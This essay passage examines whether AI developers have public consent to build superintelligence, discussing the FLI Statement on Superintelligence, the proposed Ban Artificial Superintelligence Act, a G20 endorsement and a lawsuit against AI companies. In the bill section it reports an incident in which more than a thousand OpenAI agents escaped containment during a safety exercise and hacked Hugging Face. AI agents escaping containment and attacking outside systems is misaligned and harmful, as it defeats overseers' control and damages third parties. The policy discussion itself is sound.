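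Truthdig's article accuses Altman of lying in 2016. Abandoning a plan does not prove that he never meant it. He has since said that AI companies must work within the democratic process, even if it is "messy and slower than we'd like". He could argue that governments already have elected representatives, so a company need not hold its own election. But people in most countries cannot vote for the government that regulates OpenAI, and the board he described in 2016 would have given some of them a voice.

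### Public buy-in as a condition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among them. More than 70,000 people have signed, according to the institute. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it complains that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

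The Statement has no legal force, but governments that adopted it would have to decide whose buy-in counted and how to measure it. A poll showing 70% support in the United States might satisfy an American official without including anyone in India. Even 70% support worldwide would leave nearly two and a half billion people who had not agreed. Buy-in could therefore give governments a democratic reason to end the prohibition, but developers would still not have the consent of everyone they put at risk.

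A developer can object that scientists may never agree on the safety of a system that nobody has been allowed to build, so the prohibition could last forever. The objection is serious, but researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, much as they test a drug on animals before giving it to people. Someone who thinks superintelligence would save many lives will also ask why the sick should wait for public opinion. The signatories can reply that delay withholds a benefit from the sick, whereas a reckless launch endangers people who never agreed to it.

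### A ban by Congress

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the two lawmakers cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

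The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and require companies to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. The ban would be permanent, and the United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

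Public buy-in would therefore not lift the ban unless Congress changed the law, whereas under the Statement it could. A regulator answerable to elected politicians could, however, end the pause on other advanced AI. Its approval would give companies legal permission to work in the United States, but it would not waive the claims of Americans who objected and could not count as consent from people abroad.

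A weak point of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) argued that this would criminalise today's AI. The objection has force because current models do match people at many tasks. That month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

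Other opponents reject new AI regulators. The news site Forkast reports that, just before Sanders and Casar's announcement, all the members of the G20 group of major economies endorsed principles that favour applying each sector's existing rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who co-hosted the meeting, said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Developers might cite the endorsement as approval from governments that represent most of the world's people, but some of those governments do not hold free elections, and deciding who should regulate AI does not mean agreeing to accept a chance of extinction.

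Developers can also argue that an American ban would not stop anyone in China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a race between democracies and autocracies, and he wants democracies to have the most powerful AI. If foreign developers would create the same danger anyway, a ban at home might do little to protect Americans. That is a good reason to seek international agreements first, but it does not show that Americans have given their own companies permission to endanger them.

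A strict libertarian would say that the government may ban building superintelligence only if building it violates people's rights, and that a vote in Congress can't change this. If it does violate their rights, the government may stop it even if most voters want it built.

### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

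The companies could argue that elected legislators should decide how much risk a country accepts, and that punishing executives for frank warnings would teach them to keep quiet. The nonprofits can answer that legislators already decided part of this question when they passed laws against unfair business practices, and that a warning does not give a company permission to create the danger.

If the nonprofits win, the court could order these five companies to stop, which would reduce the risk for people everywhere, including those who have never heard of the case, though other developers could carry on. If the nonprofits lose, the companies may continue under this law, but a ruling that California law does not forbid the work would not be a finding that anyone consented to it.
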